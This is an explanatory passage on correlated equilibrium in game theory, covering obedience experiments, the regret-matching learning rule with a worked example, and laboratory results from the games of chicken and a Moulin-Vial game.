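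Experiments that vary the inequality itself provide more direct evidence. Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022), in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, report that Nejat Anbarcı, Nick Feltovich and Mehmet Gürdal found greater obedience in battle of the sexes when the payoffs were more equal. They also cite earlier work by Bone, Drouvelis and Ray in which people followed a public device's recommendations more in that game than in chicken. One player's disobedience can produce the cooperative outcome in chicken, whereas in battle of the sexes it can produce an equal split only by leaving both players with less, or nothing.

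People may have disobeyed some recommendations because the arithmetic was difficult. A referee suggested to Duffy and Feltovich that the good device and the coin were easier to follow because players only had to reason with probabilities of 0, one half and 1. The bad device required thirds, and the device that was not an equilibrium required ninths. Doubt about other players cannot easily explain why obedience fell for both of these harder devices. Arithmetic alone cannot easily explain it either, because people also had poorer reasons to obey them.

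### Correlation without a device

Strangers seem unlikely to learn to correlate their choices without a mediator. In the rounds without recommendations, Duffy and Feltovich found a significant connection between the two players' choices in only 6 of 64 five-round blocks, about as many as chance would produce.

People coordinate better when they can talk to each other. Duffy and Feltovich describe an experiment that Diego Moreno and John Wooders published in 1998, in which three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, the first two players win 1 each and the third loses 2. Otherwise, the first two lose 1 each and the third wins 2. When participants could exchange messages first, including private ones, the first two players strongly coordinated their choices.

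If all three players choose at random independently, they all match a quarter of the time, and the first two lose an average of 0.5 each. If the first two secretly agree on a random choice, they match the third half the time and break even. Their gain comes entirely from the third player, whose average payoff falls from 1 to 0, so correlation here doesn't raise the total payoff or make every player better off.

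### Regret matching

Players who never communicate can still use their shared history to coordinate. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2000 that a simple rule, called regret matching, leads repeated play towards correlated equilibrium. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs and what everyone has done so far.

1. After each round, the player looks back at every round in which they chose the same action as in the last one.
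2. For each alternative, they calculate how much more or less they would have earned by choosing it in those rounds, assuming that the others had done the same things.
3. They add up these differences and divide by the total number of rounds played. The result is the regret for not having chosen the alternative.
4. If the regret is positive, they switch to the alternative with a probability proportional to it. Otherwise, they do not switch to it. They repeat their last action with whatever probability is left.

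Written as a formula, the regret for having played a instead of b over t rounds is

R(a, b) = (1/t) · Σ [u(b, s) − u(a, s)]

where the sum runs over the rounds in which the player chose a, and s is what the others did in each of them. The probability of switching from a to b is R(a, b)/μ when the regret is positive. The number μ is large enough to leave some chance of repeating a, and a larger μ makes players slower to change.

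Suppose that after ten rounds of the road game, the row player has pressed four times. The column player also pressed in three of those rounds and yielded in the other. The row player earned 4 in total from pressing and would have earned 6 by yielding. The regret is the difference, 2, divided by the ten rounds, which is 0.2. If the row player has just pressed and μ is 10, they yield in the next round with probability 0.2/10, or 0.02.

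This regret equals the amount by which past play violates the obedience constraint. In the example, both players pressed in 30 percent of rounds and only the row player pressed in 10 percent. The constraint for "press" requires the second share to be at least as large as the first, so it fails by 0.2, which is the regret. If no regret is positive, past play satisfies every obedience constraint. A mediator who then drew one past round at random and told each player only their own action from it would be using a correlated equilibrium.

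Regrets shrink because switches in opposite directions offset each other. Suppose the row player presses and yields at rates that make switches from pressing to yielding as common as switches back. If the column player presses next, yielding gives the row player 1 more than pressing, so a switch to yielding gains 1 and a switch back loses 1. These cancel on average, as they also do if the column player yields. A new round therefore adds nothing, on balance, to the positive regrets, and averaging over more rounds makes them smaller. Hart and Mas-Colell's rule reaches these rates only approximately, which makes the full proof longer.

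### Why the average may be a poor equilibrium

By the theorem, average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, but it may keep moving within the set, and the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium it reaches if it settles. In the road game, the set includes the three cards that pay 8/3 each and the three that pay only 5/3.

Players can also get stuck in a pure Nash equilibrium. If the row player presses while the column player yields, and neither regrets their action, both repeat it. Each repetition lowers their regret further, because either player would have lost 1 by switching alone. They therefore stay there permanently, with payoffs of 4 and 1. In the linear public good game with f = 2, regret matching must lead average contributions to zero, because contributing nothing is the only correlated equilibrium.

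*Outcome Selection with Algorithmic Learners* makes the same point about computer programs that learn to play games. These programs may cycle, fail to coordinate or settle on outcomes that are worse for everyone. Private messages can steer them towards correlated equilibria that give higher payoffs than mixtures of Nash equilibria do. A mediator can therefore still be useful when players learn, because it can help to select a good equilibrium.

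### What pairs do when nobody sends a signal

Friedman and colleagues tested whether people reach correlated equilibria through this kind of learning. Pairs of participants played the same game many times, without a device or any communication. In most versions they did not know each other's payoffs. Some saw what they would have earned by making a different choice, the information that regret matching uses. Others saw only their own average earnings from each action. In another version, participants also saw the other player's past actions and payoffs.

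The first game was chicken. Each player got 100 if both pressed and 500 if both yielded. If only one pressed, that player got 600 and the other got 200. Independent mixing pays an average of 350 each. Drawing from three equally likely cards, which recommend the three outcomes other than both pressing, would pay an average of about 433 each, but the pairs did not settle on that pattern. In some versions, average play was close to a pure Nash equilibrium, so one player got about 600 and the other got about 200, which is less than independent mixing pays.

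In other versions, many pairs cooperated by both yielding, which paid each player 500. No correlated equilibrium of a single round can give both players that much, even if they follow every recommendation. This cooperation was possible because the partners played together repeatedly.

The second game, based on one by Moulin and Vial, has no pure Nash equilibrium and no outcome that gives both players a high payoff.

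| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 100, 200 | 200, 100 |
| Middle | 200, 100 | 0, 0 | 100, 200 |
| Bottom | 100, 200 | 200, 100 | 0, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, each player picks each action a third of the time. A third of rounds land on the diagonal, where both players get nothing, so each averages 100. If a device instead recommends the six off-diagonal outcomes with equal probability and both players follow it, each averages 150. A row player told "top", for example, expects 150 from obeying, 100 from switching to "bottom" and 50 from switching to "middle".

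Average play in the experiment came close to this better equilibrium. Players could find it without help by taking turns to make their best reply. Suppose they start at top-centre, where the row player gets 100. The row player can get 200 by moving to "bottom", which leaves the column player with 100. The column player can then get 200 by moving to "left". If they continue this way, they pass through all six outcomes off the diagonal before returning to the start, without ever landing on the diagonal. Their average play is then exactly what the device would have produced, and both earn 50% more than in the only Nash equilibrium.

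Friedman and colleagues also estimated how individual choices responded to regret. Participants reacted strongly when another action would have paid more. When their current action had done better than the alternatives, the size of its advantage affected some participants more than others. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, it would have no effect.
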